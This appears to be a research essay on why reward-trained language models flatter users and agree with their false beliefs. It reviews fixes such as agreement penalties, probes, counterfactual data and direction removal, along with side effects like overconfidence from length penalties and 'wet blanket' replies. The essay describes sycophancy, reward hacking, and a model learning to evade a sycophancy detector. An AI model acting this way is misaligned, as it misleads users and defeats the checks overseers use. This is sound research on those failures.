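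One good defense of the maximization reading is that an ordinary sentence can be rare in a particular situation. "You're right, I made a mistake" is common in conversation, but Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs in roughly 260,000 where a user corrected the model on a fact. A reward model trained on such data has almost no evidence about when giving in is wrong, so it has to extrapolate from other cases. The low-density region would then consist of unusual combinations of prompt and reply, though each reply could look normal on its own.

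Yu and colleagues' detector could help decide between these accounts because it considers the prompt as well as the reply. If sycophantic replies produce large prediction errors, they are unusual for their prompts in a way that someone reading only the reply would miss. If the errors are small, choosing the more typical reply would not reduce sycophancy and might increase it.

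## What the fixes reveal about the cause

Each attempted fix also tests an explanation of what went wrong. If flattery and false agreement are extreme, unusual replies, penalizing unfamiliar replies should remove them. If they are ordinary replies that the reward model scores too highly, developers have to change the reward instead. If typicality bias has crowded out the alternatives, restoring variety should bring back some frank answers.

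A fix that works is limited evidence about the cause, because a large enough penalty on agreement will reduce agreement whatever produced it. Failures and side effects are often better evidence, since they show what else the reward model had associated with the behavior.

### Marking down unfamiliar replies

Yu and colleagues designed their pessimistic form of best-of-N, which they call *caution*, for reward models that overrate unusual replies. It ranks the candidates by

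$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Here $T$ is the reward model's internal features, and $P$ is the prediction of those features by a small network trained on the language model's ordinary replies. $\lambda$ sets how many points a reply loses for prediction error.

The penalty kept accuracy from collapsing at large N, and two examples suggest why. On a school math problem about laundry, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that didn't follow the required answer format. The penalty dropped it to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The missing format probably affected the penalty as much as the bad arithmetic did.

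The familiarity measure also worked better when it was based on the reward model. Accuracy at N = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% when $T$ was a randomly initialized network instead.

Pessimistic best-of-N would probably not filter out flattery. If a model already flatters, $P$ learns from many flattering replies, so its prediction error on them should be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery scores 0.3 points above frankness, and that the penalty for prediction error is 0.4 points larger for frank replies because they are rare. Ordinary best-of-N then favors the flattering reply by 0.3 points, and the pessimistic version by 0.7.

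Yu and colleagues expect their method to carry over to safety and alignment, but they tested it only on math and reasoning problems. Their results support the maximization explanation for wrong answers to such problems, but don't show whether it also explains sycophancy. A direct test would be to raise $\lambda$ on prompts that contain a user's mistake and check whether the model agrees with the mistake less often.

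### Charging for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward so that training does not make the model endorse users' false beliefs more often than the reference model does. Among all policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, so that the correction changes as little else as possible.

Their solution subtracts $\lambda$ points from every reply that endorses the false belief. Training weights each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the penalty multiplies the weight of each endorsing reply by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The average weight of endorsing replies falls from $m_1$ to $m_1 e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. Their share stays at its original level when this equals $m_0$, the average weight of correcting replies. Solving for the penalty gives

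$$\lambda = \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

or zero if $m_1$ is already no larger than $m_0$. All endorsing replies lose the same number of points, so the better-written ones still rank above the worse ones.

If every endorsing reply scores exactly 0.2 points more than every correction, the penalty is 0.2. When scores vary, the penalty depends on how hard the developers optimize. In the earlier example, endorsing replies score 1, most corrections score 0, and 5% of corrections score 5. The penalty is then 0.68 points at $\beta = 10$, but zero at $\beta = 1$, because training already favors the corrections that score 5.

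Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps the average rate of endorsement steady.

Even a perfect version of this fix would only stop the problem from growing. A model that endorses 70% of users' mistakes after supervised fine-tuning could still endorse 70% of them with the fix. Developers would also need to know which beliefs are false and which replies endorse them, including replies that do so through framing without stating the belief. Shapira and colleagues proved the formula but did not train a model with it. They warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The model would probably agree more subtly, in replies that the detector classes as neutral.

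Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar penalty. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activations and outputs a sycophancy score, and subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. The probe needed only about 400 labelled examples. A probe trained only on opinion questions treated all agreement as sycophancy, so they added questions in which a user judges whether a movie review is positive, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

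In the test, a chat model commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. GPT-4 then judged whether each comment was more positive than one written without knowing the user's opinion. Starling-LM's comments were more positive for 70% of poems when the user claimed to like them and for 7% when the user claimed to dislike them, a gap of 63 points compared with zero for an unbiased critic.

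The researchers then picked the best of N comments, with N up to 32, from another chat model, OpenChat-3.5. With the reward model UltraRM, the gap widened as N grew, but it narrowed with the penalty. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, and it narrowed faster with it.

These results favor a reward gap on ordinary replies as the cause. Best-of-32 can't make any reply more than 32 times as likely, so the extra sycophancy under UltraRM came from comments the chat model already wrote fairly often. The Starling-RM result is also evidence against the idea that optimizing any learned score leads to flattery.

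The test has weaknesses as evidence that the fix works. Some of the probe's training examples were requests for comments on poems, with neutral feedback labelled as the good answer. A model could close the gap by being equally bland to everyone, and Papadatos and Freedman compared the tone of the comments, not their accuracy or usefulness. They also didn't train a policy on the corrected reward, so the test doesn't show whether a policy would learn to evade the probe.

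### Correcting the reward model with new examples

If preference data causes the problem, better data should fix it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from a public preference dataset in which neither reply had a given feature, such as vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing reply to add the feature, then paired the rewrite with the original winner. They trained the reward models further on these counterfactual pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

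On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often the models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Results differed greatly between features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
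|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

New examples removed much of the model's error on vagueness, without any search for strange replies. We would expect this if the model had learned an ordinary preference from its data.

For sycophancy, the same treatment made the reward models worse at predicting people's choices. They had started out choosing the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, so Bharadwaj and colleagues call the result an overcorrection. This may have happened because the sycophantic rewrite is always the rejected reply in the new pairs, so a reward model can fit them by penalizing agreement in general. People split about evenly on the test pairs, which suggests that the better reply depends on the case. A fairer test would include pairs in which the preferred reply rightly agrees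 with the user.

### Erasing one direction

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. For each bias, they averaged a reward model's internal activations over examples with and without the feature and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction $p$. They then replaced each activation $h$ with

$$h - (p \cdot h)\,p,$$

which removes whatever part of the activation points along $p$. The reward model calculates its score from the rest.

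This worked well for uncertainty markers. Before the change, putting a marker on only the right answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

Removing the direction also made the reward models' preference for direct answers depend more on whether they had ranked the question correctly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored the direct version of the right answer above the hesitant one almost every time. After the removal, it did so on 65.4% of the questions it ranked correctly and 33.7% of the others. The reward model evidently had some information about its own reliability, which a general penalty on hesitation had masked. The improvement was much smaller on school math, where the two figures were 59.9% and 50.8%.

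If removing one direction eliminates a penalty, the penalty looks like a simple error in the reward. That gives little support to the idea that every fix leads to a new extreme. But Fein and colleagues scored a fixed set of answers in these tests and did not train a policy to see whether it would hedge more sensibly or just more often.

Agreement was much harder to correct. The next table shows how often AllenAI-Llama-8B gave its highest score to the user's suggestion, before and after the researchers removed the direction for agreement. The wrong suggestions come from questions the model answered correctly without a suggestion, and the right suggestions come from questions it got wrong.

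| Benchmark | Wrong suggestion, before | Wrong suggestion, after | Right suggestion, before | Right suggestion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5% | 23.2% | 70.1% | 27.5% |
| BigBench | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

Rightful agreement fell sharply on all four benchmarks, while wrongful agreement fell modestly on three and rose on the fourth. With Skywork-Qwen-8B, wrongful agreement on BigBench fell more, from 36.5% to 16.0%, but rightful agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

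Part of the trouble may be how the researchers calculated the direction. They used agreement with any suggestion, right or wrong, so removing the direction should reduce both kinds of agreement. Papadatos and Freedman had run into the same problem and changed their labels. However, when Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the reward models' activations to tell agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, it scored only between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

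Chat models may represent the difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement more clearly than reward models do. Vennemeyer and colleagues increased sycophantic agreement in chat models while leaving genuine agreement almost unchanged. If reward models don't clearly distinguish the two, they have to rely on agreement as a rough sign of quality, and removing the error would also remove the useful signal. False agreement would then be a reward gap on ordinary replies, but much harder to fix than the penalty for hedging.

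### Restoring variety

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a way to recover lost variety without training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke. A model asked for a single joke keeps giving the most likely one, but the most likely answer to a request for five is a varied list, which is closer to the range of jokes that the base model learned.

In creative writing, this prompt made replies 1.6–2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. Since the prompt does not change the model itself, preference training must have made many of the alternatives unlikely without removing them.

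GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method picks a good reply that is already common and raises the reward of rarer good replies until the optimal policy makes them all equally likely. The four equally useful openings have reference probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The last is a quarter as likely as the first, so it needs a bonus of β ln 4, or 1.39β, to become equally likely. With smaller bonuses for the second and third, all four end up at 25%. The researchers report more diversity with no loss of quality in language tasks and in a model that designs molecules.

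Neither group lists sycophancy or caveats among its tasks, so the success of these methods supports typicality bias as a cause of repetitive jokes but not of flattery. One could extend the first method to flattery by asking a model for five assessments of a poem with their probabilities. If all five were full of praise, lost variety would be a poor explanation for the flattery. Frank assessments would be harder to interpret, because asking for several opinions invites disagreement. Restoring the reference model's range would also help little where that model already agrees with most users, as the small open models that Yang and colleagues tested did.

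Rescaling the reward would also make the two explanations harder to tell apart. If a frank reply and a flattering one both count as good, the method makes them equally likely, and a small bonus for flattery stops mattering. Flattery would then become less common whether it had spread because of its bonus or its familiarity. If the reward model scored the frank reply too low to count as good, the method would not make it more likely.

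### When a correction creates another fault

Length bias has the longest history of attempted fixes, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school math problems with right answers that were either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. DeBERTa scored the concise right answers above the wrong ones 49.5% of the time, and the padded right answers 83.7% of the time.

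AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, preferred the right answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% of the time when it was padded. In many cases, it had learned to favor a shorter wrong answer over a long right one. Removing the direction for length raised the rate for padded answers to 75.5%, so the overcorrection was largely reversible.

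A correction can also move the problem to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They repeated the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
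| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization moving from one flaw in the reward to another. Hedges add length, and reward models already tend to score confident replies higher, so a policy under pressure to be brief gains reward in two ways by dropping them.

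The penalty also applies directly to hedging. At the strongest setting it subtracts 0.08 points per token, so the roughly seven tokens of "I'm not entirely sure, but" reduce the score by 0.56, which is a lot compared with the β of 0.02 in this experiment. Some of the lost accuracy may also have a simpler cause, if the shorter replies left out reasoning that the model needed.

The same paper found that the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in to users. The penalty might have been expected to increase agreement, because replies that agree with the user can be shorter. In 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. But a correlation between two features doesn't guarantee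 that suppressing one will increase the other.

The overcorrection from counterfactual training and the slight rise in Claude Sonnet 5's "wet blanket" replies suggest, but don't establish, that penalties on flattery reduce warmth and agreement whether or not the user deserves them.

Developers could easily miss such effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of replies cannot, in general, distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots. They construct four cases that share a reward model, correction and test results, and differ only in the reference model. After training, one policy is better with no side effects, one is better but has picked up another bias, one has swapped biases without improving, and one is worse. Each policy moves toward different replies during training, and the corrected reward may behave differently on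 those than on the test replies.

One published method for removing length bias cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across replies to many prompts. But best-of-N compares replies to the *same* prompt, and in that comparison the method left all four newer reward models favoring shorter replies on one benchmark. On a math benchmark, it lowered best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

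Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in an optimized policy's replies, whichever one the correction targets. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a side effect of this kind. Five made the replies worse in at least one setting. Twelve improved them but were not adequately checked for effects on other biases, and the remaining 13 were published without any measurement of the quality of an optimized policy's replies.

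The shift from long answers to overconfident ones resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, except that the new fault, a short, confident, wrong answer, is familiar rather than strange. Correlated features in ordinary text are enough to explain it, so researchers cannot decide between the two readings from one substitution. They could decide from a longer series of repairs, by penalizing each new habit in turn and checking whether the replies become steadily stranger or settle into plain, acceptable prose.
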